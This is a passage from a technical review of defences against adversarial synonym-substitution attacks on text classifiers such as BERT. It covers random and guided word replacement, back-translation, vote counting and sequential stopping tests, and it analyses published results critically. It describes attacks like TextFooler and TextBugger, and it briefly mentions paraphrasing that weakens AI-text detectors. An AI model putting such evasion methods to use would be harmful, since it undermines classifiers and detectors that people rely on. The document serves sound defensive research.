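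On average, a random sample contains the same proportion of altered words as the full text. If a classifier averaged the evidence from each word, a typical sample would mislead it as much as the full text does, and the vote would usually fail. The vote's success suggests that these classifiers react to combinations of words, which sampling breaks up. This indirectly supports the view that an attacker's replacements depend on one another or on the words around them.

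The methods can also be combined. Swenor (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on NLP Models*, made several copies of each sentence in an IMDB review, and in each copy corrected the spelling of random words, replaced them with synonyms or dropped them. The classifier labelled each edited sentence separately, and the review took the majority label. The classifier's accuracy was 80 percent before the attacks and between 0 and 44 percent under seven attacks. The vote raised it to between 77 and 83 percent for six of the attacks and to 60 percent for the seventh. Swenor did not test the vote without the random edits, so some or all of the improvement may have come from classifying sentences separately.

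### How often a variant returns to the true label

Dong and colleagues tested the method's basic assumption directly. They attacked 300 texts for each combination of classifier and attack, kept the successful attacks, and made 100 variants of each adversarial text with each generator. They measured the percentage of variants that received the true label. The texts were news stories in four categories, one-sentence film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and longer reviews from IMDB. Each pair of numbers below gives the result for TextCNN, a convolutional network, and then for an LSTM.

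| Attack | Dataset | Adversarial texts | Random replacement | Guided replacement | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAs | News | 149 / 159 | 69% / 71% | 68% / 67% | 80% / 80% |
| SEAs | Rotten Tomatoes | 222 / 210 | 80% / 66% | 78% / 65% | 90% / 85% |
| SEAs | IMDB | 168 / 166 | 88% / 53% | 79% / 55% | 87% / 81% |
| TextBugger | News | 165 / 182 | 92% / 88% | 81% / 80% | 84% / 89% |
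| TextBugger | Rotten Tomatoes | 229 / 231 | 86% / 80% | 80% / 70% | 83% / 80% |
| TextBugger | IMDB | 227 / 267 | 98% / 85% | 91% / 81% | 91% / 92% |
| TextFooler | News | 99 / 97 | **38% / 40%** | 53% / 65% | 78% / 84% |
| TextFooler | Rotten Tomatoes | 273 / 279 | 60% / 62% | 58% / 55% | 84% / 76% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 229 / 280 | 83% / 59% | 78% / 67% | 95% / 94% |

The true label's share averaged 72 percent with random replacement, 71 percent with guided replacement and 85 percent with back-translation. Searching for suspicious words therefore had no overall advantage over choosing words at random. Back-translation was also the most consistent, with no result below 76 percent. It worked well even against SEAs, which are themselves produced by back-translation.

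Dong and colleagues state that more than 50 percent of the variants received the true label in every case, but two results contradict this. For news texts altered by TextFooler, TextCNN gave the true label to only 38 percent of the variants made by random replacement, and the LSTM to 40 percent.

They suggest that TextFooler's texts are harder to restore because they are closer in meaning to the originals, but it isn't clear why closeness in meaning would make random changes less effective. The four possible labels can't be the whole explanation either, since random replacement reached 92 and 88 percent against TextBugger on the same dataset.

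The limit of four replacements may be more important. Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that TextFooler changed about 9 of every 39 words in a different collection of news texts. Four random replacements in such a text would reach only about one altered word on average, and its replacement might be equally misleading.

The high shares on IMDB are harder to explain. If an attack altered one word in ten, four random replacements would miss every altered word in about two-thirds of the variants ($0.9^4 = 0.66$). Yet 98 percent of TextCNN's variants returned to the true label after a TextBugger attack and 83 percent after TextFooler, so many of them must still have contained every altered word. A curved decision boundary close to the text could produce this result.

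How the variants were selected could also produce it. Dong and colleagues' full system discards any variant on which the two classifiers disagree too much, and they do not say whether they did the same in this test. If they did, the table covers only the variants they kept, and the shares among all variants could be lower.

### What an average share says about individual texts

As with the masking test, an average share above 50 percent does not show that the true label has a majority for every text, but it does set a minimum on how many texts have one. Suppose that the average share is $\bar{s}$ and that the true label has a majority for a fraction $q$ of the texts. Those texts can have shares of at most 1, and the others at most one half, so

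$$\bar{s} \leq q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q \geq 2\bar{s} - 1$$

If an average of 85 percent of each text's perturbed copies recover the true label, a majority vote is guaranteed to recover it for at least 70 percent of the texts. An average of 72 percent guarantees this for at least 44 percent of the texts, and the 53 percent that guided replacement achieved on TextFooler's news texts guarantees it for only 6 percent. The actual numbers may be much higher, but Dong and colleagues do not report how the shares varied between texts.

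By the same reasoning, the vote could succeed for most texts even if the true label gets an average of 38 percent of the votes. If the true label got just over half the votes for some texts and none for the rest, it could have a majority for almost 76 percent of all texts. With four labels, it can also win with less than half the votes.

The system can also recover few texts even when most variants get the true label. Against SEAs on news texts, TextCNN assigned the true label to 69 percent of randomly replaced variants on average. But the complete system, which accepts a label only when about 80 percent or more of the variants share it, recovered only 31 of the 131 texts it flagged.

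### How many words to change

Wang and colleagues replaced far more words than Dong and colleagues did. They drew synonyms from WordNet and from up to six of each word's neighbours in the kind of word vectors TextFooler uses. To find the best replacement rate, they used the same attack, classifier and news dataset as in their masking test. They repeated each measurement five times, with 25 variants per text. Recovery improved as the replacement rate rose to 60 percent and then levelled off, with little loss of accuracy on clean text.

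Wang and colleagues' generator doesn't replace the most frequent words in the training data, because replacing words such as "the" does nothing against the attack and can confuse the classifier. Exempting the top 2 percent of words gave the best results, and exempting more reduced recovery significantly. They explain that the generator could then no longer replace enough words to remove the attack. But the words TextFooler inserts are mostly rare, so the generator could often still replace them even if more common words were exempt. Changing the surrounding words may therefore matter too.

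The program's rate is set to 60 percent, but the variants that Wang and colleagues publish change a much smaller proportion of the words. Their three variants of a 35-word story about a security flaw in web browsers each differ from the adversarial text in only five or six words, or about one in six. The generator cannot change exempted words or words without a listed synonym, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

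Random replacement also undid an attack on the same story. TextFooler had changed "features" to "hallmarks" and "flaw" to "weakness", among other changes, and the classifier labelled the result "world" with 54 percent confidence. One variant happened to restore both original words. Together, the variants gave the correct label, "science and technology", with 94 percent confidence.

The quality of the synonym lists may determine how many replaced words a classifier can tolerate. On the same news dataset, Wang and colleagues' method lowered BERT's clean accuracy by only 0.3 points without extra training, while replacing 40 percent of the words in Hauser and colleagues' experiment lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points. Hauser and colleagues accepted any word above a fairly low similarity score. They also combined 8 variants instead of 25, which makes the comparison less clear.

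### Whether the variants keep their meaning

Some of the changes in the browser story make no sense. In one variant the flaw "blue users at risk", and another changes the browsers' popular "features" to "authentication". A reader could still tell that the story is about technology, and the classifier also identified it as technology.

Such errors are likely because the usual sources of synonyms ignore context. WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which is right for a travel agent's advice but wrong for "I highly recommend it" in a film review. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced using WordNet. Only 20 percent of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75 percent had a different sense. An attacker chooses replacements that harm the classifier's prediction, so random draws from WordNet may match the original sense more often.

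Word vectors did no better, even without an attacker selecting the replacements. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 1.2 WordNet synonyms, of which 0.2 had the right sense. Another 1.6 were different forms of the same word. They counted the remaining 27 as unsuitable because WordNet did not list them, and did not ask readers to judge them. This test is strict, and Wang and colleagues' limit of six neighbours should exclude many of the worst candidates.

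Filtering the variants with a sentence encoder, as TextFooler filters its candidates, could still easily let through a variant that turns praise into criticism. Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores fell by about as much when they replaced words with synonyms as when they replaced them with antonyms.

People's judgements of whether adversarial changes preserve meaning depend heavily on the question they are asked. When Jin and colleagues asked people to compare whole film reviews with TextFooler's versions, the average similarity was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hauser and colleagues highlighted a single replacement in a short passage and asked people whether it preserved the meaning. Only 24 percent of TextFooler's replacements scored above "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues argue that readers often overlook the differences between long, nearly identical texts.

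*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports worse results for an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a language model's suggestions. Human judges found that only 7 percent of the altered texts kept their meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. All the texts came from a fact-checking dataset, where changing a single word can make a true claim false.

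These three human checks cover only attackers' texts, and none of the voting experiments above included human judgments of the defender's variants. Hauser and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether a text is still a valid input after random words replace 40 percent of it.

Voting can still work when variants lose some meaning, because a variant needs to preserve only what determines the label. A garbled news story usually keeps its topic, but changing one word can alter a film review's verdict or the truth of a factual claim. Preserving meaning matters more when the system shows a variant to the user as a suggested correction, as Dong and colleagues' system does.

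Paraphrases that preserve a document's meaning may also fail to restore its label. Detectors of AI-generated text label a document by who or what wrote it, which they judge from its style. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), researchers made five paraphrases of each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents and scored the paraphrases instead of the originals. They measured the chance that a machine-written document would score higher than a human-written one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. For one widely used detector, this chance fell from 0.95 to 0.81. For machine-written documents that an attacker had already paraphrased, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77. The paraphrasing software had replaced much of the original author's style with its own.

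Lighter editing does less damage to labels of this kind. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that another detector's accuracy fell gradually as synonyms replaced more of the words, and more sharply under paraphrasing. Dong and colleagues found the reverse for topic and sentiment, where back-translation restored more labels than synonym replacement did.

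## Counting the votes and deciding when to stop

The defender has to combine the classifier's results for the variants into one label. The simplest rule gives each variant one vote, regardless of the classifier's confidence. Wang and colleagues instead add up each label's logits across all the variants and return the label with the highest total. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities.

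### Counting labels or adding up scores

The two rules disagree when a minority of the variants have much larger margins than the majority. Suppose that 15 of 25 variants of an adversarial film review keep the wrong label with a margin of −0.2 each, and the other 10 return to the true label with a margin of +0.8. Counting returns the wrong label by 15 votes to 10. Adding gives a total margin of

$$15 \times (-0.2) + 10 \times 0.8 = +5$$

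and returns the true label. With two labels and many variants, counting depends on the median margin and adding depends on the mean. If the margins follow a bell curve, the mean and median coincide and so do the two results.

Attacks that stop as soon as the label flips could well produce the lopsided pattern in this example. A variant that keeps all of the attacker's words stays just past the decision boundary, while one that loses a harmful word may move a long way back across it. In Wang and colleagues' browser story, the classifier gave the original text its true label with 99 percent confidence, but gave the adversarial version the wrong label with only 54 percent.

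Adding scores fails in the opposite case, where most variants favor the true label by a small margin and a few synonyms push the rest strongly toward a wrong one. Logits have no upper limit, so one extreme variant can outweigh many moderate ones. A defender can limit this effect by averaging probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which combines several image classifiers, calls averaging either logits or probabilities soft voting and calls counting labels hard voting.

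Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared counting votes with adding scores on text. They protected BERT with two existing defences: SAFER, which replaces random words with synonyms, and RanMASK, which masks random words. They then attacked 1,000 news texts with TextFooler, which could query the defended classifier. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy under this attack was 19.1 percent.

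| Defence | Clean accuracy, either rule | Accuracy under attack, scores added | Accuracy under attack, labels counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Counting looks far better, but they attribute its advantage to being harder for an attacker to search against. A greedy attacker needs to see the score for the true label fall after each replacement. When the variants differ only slightly, nearly all of them vote the same way, and one new synonym often leaves the count unchanged. The attacker then gives up on that word, even if the synonym has lowered the underlying scores. Counting helped least with 90 percent of the words masked, presumably because those variants disagree more, so their vote shares still guide the search.

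Li, Xu and colleagues think the comparison may be unfair for this reason, and recommend adding up scores when testing whether a defence works. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) also reports an advantage for counting votes, when the votes come from several models. Neither result shows which rule recovers more labels from finished adversarial texts. In that setting the attacker's search is already over, and the better rule depends on how the margins are distributed.

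### How many variants to count

Suppose that the generator makes each variant independently and that a fraction $s$ of all the variants it could make would receive the true label. With two labels and an odd number $N$ of variants, the true label wins the count with probability

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} s^k (1-s)^{N-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ variants receive the true label, and the sum covers every $k$ that amounts to a majority.

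| Variants | $s$ = 0.70 | $s$ = 0.55 | $s$ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% | 41% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

Adding variants makes the vote more likely to return the true label when that label's share $s$ is above one half and less likely when it is below, as in the earlier case of a flat boundary. The vote converges on the most common label among the variants the generator could make, which may not be the true one. To change $s$, the defender needs a different generator or classifier.

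The table also shows that the number of variants needed depends heavily on how close the vote is. At a share of 0.70, 25 variants are plenty, but at 0.55 even a vote over 101 variants returns the wrong label for about one text in six.

Wang and colleagues tested how the number of variants affects accuracy, using the same attack, classifier and news dataset as in their test of replacement rates. Accuracy on both adversarial and ordinary texts was lowest with a single variant, rose as they added more, and levelled off at about 10. They used 25 in their main experiments to be safe.

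A plateau this early suggests that most of these texts had a clear majority for one label, whether true or false, because accuracy would keep climbing well beyond 25 variants if the true label typically received about 55% of the votes. With majorities this clear, the adversarial texts that the vote still got wrong would probably stay wrong with any number of variants. Wang and colleagues added scores instead of counting labels, but the same reasoning applies to the average margin. The figure of 10 variants comes from one classifier, one attack and one dataset, and a generator that produces closer votes would need more.

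### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A fixed number of variants is more than necessary when the first few all agree, and may be too few when they do not. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such cases in the 1940s. After each observation, the test compares the probability of the results so far under two hypotheses, and it stops once the results favour one strongly enough.

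Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, applied the test to images. They made small random changes to the classifier instead of the image, and checked whether the label changed more often than it does for normal images. With their best type of change, they detected 96.4 percent of the adversarial images of handwritten digits, using an average of 74 altered classifiers per image.

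Dong and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, use the test to choose a label for a text. Their threshold for the share of variants with a given label is 0.8. An observed share very close to 0.8 would take a great many variants to place on one side or the other, so they add an indifference margin of 0.16. For each candidate label, the test then compares a share of $0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96$ with a share of $0.8 - 0.16 = 0.64$. If $z$ of the first $k$ variants have the label, the ratio of the two probabilities is

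$$R = \frac{0.64^{z} \, (1-0.64)^{k-z}}{0.96^{z} \, (1-0.96)^{k-z}} = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{z} 9^{\,k-z}$$

Each vote for the label multiplies $R$ by 2/3, and each vote against it multiplies $R$ by 9. Dong and colleagues set both error bounds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 0.1. The test accepts the label when $R$ is at most $\beta/(1-\alpha) = 1/9$, rejects it when $R$ is at least $(1-\beta)/\alpha = 9$, and otherwise continues with another variant.

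| Votes for | Votes against | $R$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.13 | continue |
| 6 | 0 | 0.09 | accept |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 | continue |
| 11 | 1 | 0.10 | accept |
| 6 | 2 | 7.1 | continue |
| 5 | 2 | 10.7 | reject |

Six votes in a row are enough to accept a label, as are 11 out of 12. But a single vote against cancels more than five votes in favour. To find the share at which a label neither gains nor loses ground on average, set the expected change in the logarithm of $R$ to zero:

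$$s \ln\frac{2}{3} + (1-s)\ln 9 = 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 9 + \ln 1.5} \approx 0.84$$

A label shared by fewer than about 84 percent of the variants therefore tends towards rejection, even if it has a clear majority. Dong and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their published formula and settings. The acceptance rates in the next table also follow from these, assuming an unlimited supply of independent variants.

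| Label's share of variants | Wins a count of 25, two labels | Accepted by the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 6% |
| 70% | 98% | 16% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 96% | over 99.9% | 97% |

A label given to 70 percent of the variants would win almost every ordinary count, but the test rejects it about five times out of six. With only two labels, the other has 30 percent and almost never passes, so the test usually returns no label. This may largely explain why Dong and colleagues' complete system recovered so few paraphrased news texts even though most of the variants received the true label.

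A strict test makes sense if a wrong correction does more harm than no correction, because it also rejects wrong labels that have only a modest majority. The only constraint Dong and colleagues mention is that the threshold should exceed 0.5, so that at most one label can qualify.

### Testing for a lead instead of a large majority

A defender who only wants the most common label could use a lower baseline. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this for self-consistency, a technique that asks a language model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. *ConSol* counts only the votes for the two leading answers and tests whether the leader's share of those votes is greater than one half.

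In their example, they compare a share of 0.5 with a share of 0.6. A high ratio now favours the leader. Each vote for the leader multiplies the ratio by 1.2, and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.8. The ratio tends to rise when the leader's share exceeds about 55 percent, instead of 84 percent. This lower threshold requires more variants when the vote is one-sided. With Dong and colleagues' error bounds, the leader would need 13 straight votes instead of 6. If it had 70 percent of the votes, the test would typically take around 36 variants.

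In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used a more sensitive version of the test and set it to stop readily when no answer stood out. With the model o3-mini at its medium setting, they answered 90 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly, the same as with a fixed 40 answers per problem, while generating 85 percent less text. Their answers came from repeated attempts at the same question, so the saving may not carry over to altered copies of an adversarial text.

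### What the error bounds cover

Checking the count after every variant creates many opportunities to stop on a lucky streak. Lee and colleagues criticise an earlier stopping rule for neglecting this. According to *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), that rule first assumes that every possible share for the leading answer is equally likely. It then updates this assumption with the votes for the top two answers, and stops when it is likely enough that the leader's true share exceeds one half.

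If the required probability is 95 percent, four straight votes for the same label are enough, because the probability is then $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97 percent. But when two labels are equally common, the first four votes will all agree 12.5 percent of the time, so the rule would produce a winner at least that often, and more often as sampling continues.

Wald's thresholds allow for repeated checks. With Dong and colleagues' settings, any sequence of votes that ends in acceptance is at least nine times as probable if the label's share is 0.96 as it is if the share is 0.64. The test can therefore accept a label with a share of 0.64 no more than one time in nine, however often it checks. (Its actual rate, calculated in the same way as the table, is about 9 percent.)

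These bounds concern the share of variants that have the label, not the chance that the label is true. Dong and colleagues, however, define the tested quantity as the probability that a label is the true one, estimate it by the vote share, and describe an accepted label as true with a bounded error. That description would be correct only if a large enough vote share guaranteed that the label was true. If 96 percent of the variants carry the same wrong label, the test will accept it 97 percent of the time.

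*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this limit explicitly. Its stopping rule for language models has proven error bounds in one of its two modes, but every guarantee concerns the majority answer. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the rule will identify it with the same confidence as a correct one.

As a safeguard, Dong and colleagues rule out a label before the vote if both of their classifiers gave it to the flagged text. The attacker's label then cannot win, although variants that receive it still count against the other labels.

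The safeguard can rule out the correct label when the alarm is false. If both classifiers labeled an ordinary text correctly and the detector flagged it only because their probabilities differed, the published procedure can never return that label. But Dong and colleagues report correct labels for more than 80 percent of their false alarms, and say that most of these arose from differing probabilities. Either the classifiers disagreed on the label in most of these texts, or the program differs from the published procedure.

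### A vote that took 627 attempts

Dong and colleagues illustrate the test with a news headline, "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking", whose true label is "business". TextBugger changed it to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", and the classifier labelled the result "science and technology". The procedure then made variants by back-translation.

The settings in this example are stricter than those in the main experiments. The error bounds are 0.001 and the indifference margin is 0.15, so a vote for a label multiplies the ratio by about 0.68 and a vote against multiplies it by 7. The thresholds are about 1/999 and 999. Accepting a label now takes at least 19 votes, even if all of them are for it. The ratio still stays level on average when about 84 percent of the votes are for the label.

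The procedure discards any variant that its detector flags as suspicious, and it starts testing a label only when a variant with that label passes the detector. It started testing "business" at the 31st attempt, so it must have discarded the first 30 variants. It started testing "health" at the 51st attempt and "entertainment" at the 73rd, and rejected them at the 275th and 278th. It rejected "science and technology" as soon as that label appeared. It accepted "business" at the 627th attempt.

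Because some variants are discarded, 627 attempts yield fewer than 627 votes, but each attempt still takes time. At Dong and colleagues' average of 1.44 seconds per back-translation, processing the headline would take about 15 minutes. The 627 attempts would also nearly exhaust the limit of 650 variants per text in their main experiments.

Most votes were shorter under the main settings. Dong and colleagues' running times imply averages of about 108 variants per text with random replacement, 85 with back-translation and 11 with guided replacement. They attribute the low figure for guided replacement to its focus on the classifiers' disagreement, which helps its variants get past the detector. The other two averages are far above the minimum of six votes, probably in large part because many variants were discarded.

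### Ties, many labels and votes without a winner

With two labels, an odd number of variants rules out ties, which are otherwise fairly common. If the true label has a share of 0.70, a vote over 10 variants ends 5–5 about 10 percent of the time. With three or more labels, an odd number of variants can still produce a tie, such as 10–10–5 with 25 votes. The defender can break a tie by comparing the summed scores, which are almost never exactly equal, or by drawing more variants.

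Dong and colleagues expect that a vote among many labels will need more variants. Liu and colleagues give a formula that separates the effect of the number of labels from that of the closeness of the contest. If there are $K$ labels, and the most common one leads the next by a gap $\Delta$ in share, the chance that a count of $N$ variants returns any other label is at most

$$(K-1)\,e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

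With four labels and a gap of 0.4, 52 variants bring this limit below 5 percent. Ten labels require 65. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the requirements rise to 819 and 1,039, so the gap matters far more than the number of labels. The formula also overestimates how many variants are needed. When two labels split 70 to 30, it gives 38, but the exact calculation puts the error below 2 percent with 25.

Extra labels matter more when a rule requires a majority, because the most common answer can be well ahead of every single rival but have fewer votes than all the rivals together. *CITE* (2026), another stopping rule for language models, handles this case by testing only whether an answer is the most common. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) has the same goal but aims to use fewer samples by drawing on the full set of probabilities behind each answer, much as adding scores uses more information than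 counting labels.

Dong and colleagues' test is at the other extreme. In the earlier news story example, with 8 votes for "business", 7 for "science" and 5 for "world", it would almost certainly have rejected all three labels long before the 20th variant.

The order of the votes also matters. Under the main settings, a label that first appears on the third usable variant or later already has at least two votes against it. Its ratio is at least $9^2 \times 2/3 = 54$, so the test rejects it at once. The procedure never retests a rejected label, even if every later variant receives that label, so only the labels of the first two usable variants can win.

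Dong and colleagues argue that the procedure always ends, because there are finitely many labels and the test for each one must finish. But if every test finishes by rejecting its label, the published procedure keeps making variants, with nothing left to test, until it reaches the limit of 650. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a limited supply of variants may leave no label accepted, but the procedure has no step for choosing one in that case.

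The stopping rule from Liu and colleagues can stop early with an answer, use its full budget and return the majority answer, or report that the budget is too small to decide. They tested a version without proven guarantees on school mathematics problems, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. This version drew 22 percent fewer answers than a fixed eight per problem, but gave no answer for 19 percent of the problems. When the budget is too small, a text classifier that must always return something could return the most common label so far, keep the original label, or pass the text to a person.

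## Complete systems: when they vote and how many labels they recover

A defender with a generator and a rule for counting votes must still decide which texts to vote on. Voting on every text takes computing time and can replace correct labels with wrong ones. Voting only on texts selected by a gate limits both problems, but an adversarial text that the gate misses keeps its wrong label.

### Comparing two classifiers

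Dong and colleagues' gate compares the labels from two classifiers, TextCNN and an LSTM. Its simplest version flags a text only when the two labels differ, so it misses adversarial texts that get the same wrong label from both. Between 20 and 55 percent of the adversarial texts that TextBugger made against one classifier also fooled the other, depending on the dataset and on which classifier it attacked.

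The full gate therefore also flags a text when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities reaches a threshold, which ranges from about 0.03 for news to 0.18 for long film reviews. To set each threshold, Dong and colleagues collected the texts that the classifier mislabelled, added an equal number that it labelled correctly, and searched for the value that best separated the two groups. This procedure requires no examples of attacks, which is useful because a defender rarely knows what the next attack will be.

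The table compares the simple gate with the full one on their 3,642 adversarial texts and equal number of normal texts.

| Gate | Classifier attacked | Adversarial texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that were normal | Share of normal texts flagged (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | TextCNN | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| Labels only | LSTM | 65% | 8% | 6% |
| Labels and probabilities | TextCNN | 82% | 26% | 29% |
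| Labels and probabilities | LSTM | 83% | 21% | 22% |

The fourth column is the false-positive rate that Dong and colleagues publish. The last column converts it into a share of all normal texts.

Adding a comparison of probabilities raises the rates of correct and false alarms by similar amounts. For TextCNN, it catches another 22 of every 100 adversarial texts and wrongly flags another 21 of every 100 normal ones. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, it would wrongly flag about 90 more normal texts for each additional adversarial text it caught.

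The gate performed worst on one-sentence film reviews. It caught between 63 and 79 percent of the adversarial reviews, and by the same calculation it flagged about 26 percent of the normal ones for the LSTM and about 40 percent for TextCNN. Both classifiers mislabel at least a fifth of ordinary reviews of this kind, so there are many doubtful cases on which they can disagree.

### What the gated vote recovers

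For each flagged text, the system makes variants and runs the sequential test on their labels. The published recovery rates below are averages over three datasets and two classifiers. The last column gives the result of a trained spelling corrector for comparison.

| Attack | Random replacement | Guided replacement | Back-translation | Spelling corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAs | 41% | 48% | 75% | 30% |
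| TextBugger | 68% | 64% | 84% | 42% |
| TextFooler | 49% | 51% | 73% | 34% |
| All three | 53% | 54% | 77% | 35% |

In Dong and colleagues' tests, back-translation recovers 79 percent of labels averaged over SEAs and TextBugger, or 77 percent with TextFooler included, but takes about 122 seconds per text. Guided replacement takes one second and recovers 54 percent. Random replacement is slower than guided replacement and recovers slightly fewer labels, at 59 seconds and 53 percent. Dong and colleagues summarise these results as repairing about 80 percent of adversarial texts in as little as one second, which combines back-translation's recovery rate with guided replacement's speed. When they recommend guided replacement for online use, they also give its recovery rate as 77 percent, which contradicts their own results.

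The times are for a system that makes its variants one after another. A service could shorten the times by making many variants at once. The gate takes about a hundredth of a second.

Most of the vote's recovery rates also fit counts that include only flagged texts, such as 92 of 131 for paraphrased news texts. The spelling corrector's rate for the same texts, 27.52 percent, corresponds to 41 of all 149. The vote's rate is therefore calculated over fewer texts than the corrector's.

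Multiplying each back-translation rate by the matching detection rate gives an average recovery rate of about 64 percent over all adversarial texts. This estimate is inferred from the published percentages and may be slightly low. Three of the TextFooler percentages match fractions of all the texts, such as 150 of 273, so they may not need to be multiplied by the detection rate. Leaving those three as published raises the estimate to about 66 percent. The same calculation gives around 45 percent for each kind of synonym replacement.

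Even after this correction, back-translation does better than retraining the classifier. Dong and colleagues retrained their classifiers after adding adversarial texts from TextBugger and TextFooler, amounting to a tenth of the original training data. The retrained classifiers gave the true label to 52 percent of the adversarial texts from these two attacks, compared with a published 78.5 percent for the vote, or roughly 70 percent after correction.

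True labels are easier to recover for some classifiers than for others. TextBugger fooled TextCNN on 55 percent of news texts and another classifier, FastText, on 78 percent. Guided replacement recovered the labels of 68 percent of the flagged texts for TextCNN and 74 percent for FastText. Dong and colleagues suggest that when small changes easily fool a classifier, they can also easily correct it, since the defender uses the same kind of change as the attacker.

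### Texts aimed at another classifier

An attacker without access to the defender's classifiers may compute the attack against a different one and hope that it also fools the defender's. To test this on news texts, Dong and colleagues added a third classifier, a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. They attacked each of the three in turn with TextBugger and defended with the other two, using 1,000 adversarial texts each time. The gate flagged 89 percent of these texts on average, and the system returned the true label for 56 percent.

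A defender might have done about as well with an undefended classifier that the attack did not target, because many texts aimed at one classifier do not fool another. In the earlier transfer test, the undefended LSTM correctly labelled 46 percent of the news texts aimed at TextCNN, and the complete system with the LSTM and BiLSTM returned the true label for 46 percent of such texts. For texts aimed at the LSTM, the undefended TextCNN labelled 59 percent correctly, and the system with TextCNN and the BiLSTM labelled 61 percent correctly.

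The match could be partly chance, because the two tests may have used different samples and the second may count only flagged texts. But the system's design could also explain it. Its gate flags nearly nine in ten of these texts, including many that the defending classifiers label correctly. When both classifiers label a flagged text correctly, the safeguard meant to exclude the attacker's label excludes the true label instead.

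### Using the vote itself as the gate

Wang and colleagues need only one classifier. They run the vote on every incoming text and flag the text if the voted label differs from the classifier's original label. The two labels match for an unflagged text, so the output is always the voted label.

The gate in this system therefore flags suspected adversarial texts, but it doesn't change the label a user receives or save computation. In practice, the system works like those of Rusert and Srinivasan and of Swenor, which have no gate and vote on every text.

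Wang and colleagues tested the method with static attacks on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets: news stories, IMDB reviews and questions from Yahoo! Answers. The classifier sorts the questions into ten topics. The five attacks, which all replace words with synonyms, were PWWS, TextFooler, a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm search and an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels, not its probabilities. The table gives accuracy averaged over the attacks, where "CNN" is the convolutional network.

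| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy: no vote | Clean accuracy: vote | Under attack: no vote | Under attack: vote | Successful attacks undone (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CNN | 92.1% | 91.3% | 36.8% | 86.0% | 89% |
| News | BERT | 94.9% | 94.6% | 65.2% | 91.7% | 89% |
| News | RoBERTa | 93.5% | 93.4% | 72.2% | 90.8% | 87% |
| IMDB | CNN | 87.2% | 86.3% | 5.7% | 80.3% | 92% |
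| IMDB | BERT | 91.9% | 92.1% | 14.6% | 88.7% | 96% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 94.2% | 94.6% | 22.3% | 90.3% | 95% |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 69.5% | 69.3% | 4.2% | 62.5% | 89% |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 76.7% | 75.8% | 15.5% | 69.5% | 88% |
| Yahoo! Answers | RoBERTa | 74.7% | 76.0% | 26.0% | 67.7% | 86% |

(For BERT on news, the published average under attack with the vote is 92.8 percent, but the five results behind it average 91.7.)

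The last column estimates the recovery rate over all adversarial texts, which Wang and colleagues do not report. BERT labelled 91.9 percent of the film reviews correctly before the attacks and 14.6 percent afterwards, so the attacks succeeded on 77.3 percent of the reviews. The vote raised accuracy by 74.1 points, which gives

$$\frac{88.7 - 14.6}{91.9 - 14.6} \approx 0.96$$

This assumes that the vote did not change the labels of any other reviews. If the vote also corrected every review that BERT had mislabelled before the attack, the recovery rate would be 85 percent.

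These rates are about twice the roughly 45 percent that Dong and colleagues' system appears to reach with random replacement. The gap is larger for TextFooler's attack on a convolutional network that classifies news, where Wang and colleagues' vote undid about 91 percent of the successful attacks and Dong and colleagues' system recovered 37 percent. The two groups used different news collections, but several design choices also favour Wang and colleagues' method. It aims to replace 60 to 80 percent of the words instead of at most four words, always returns the leading label instead of requiring a very large majority, and has no separate gate that an attack could get through undetected. Neither group tested these choices one at a time across the two designs, so their relative importance is unknown.

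The vote also worked on Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics. Accuracy under attack was 63 to 70 percent, compared with the classifiers' accuracy of only 70 to 77 percent on unattacked questions.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

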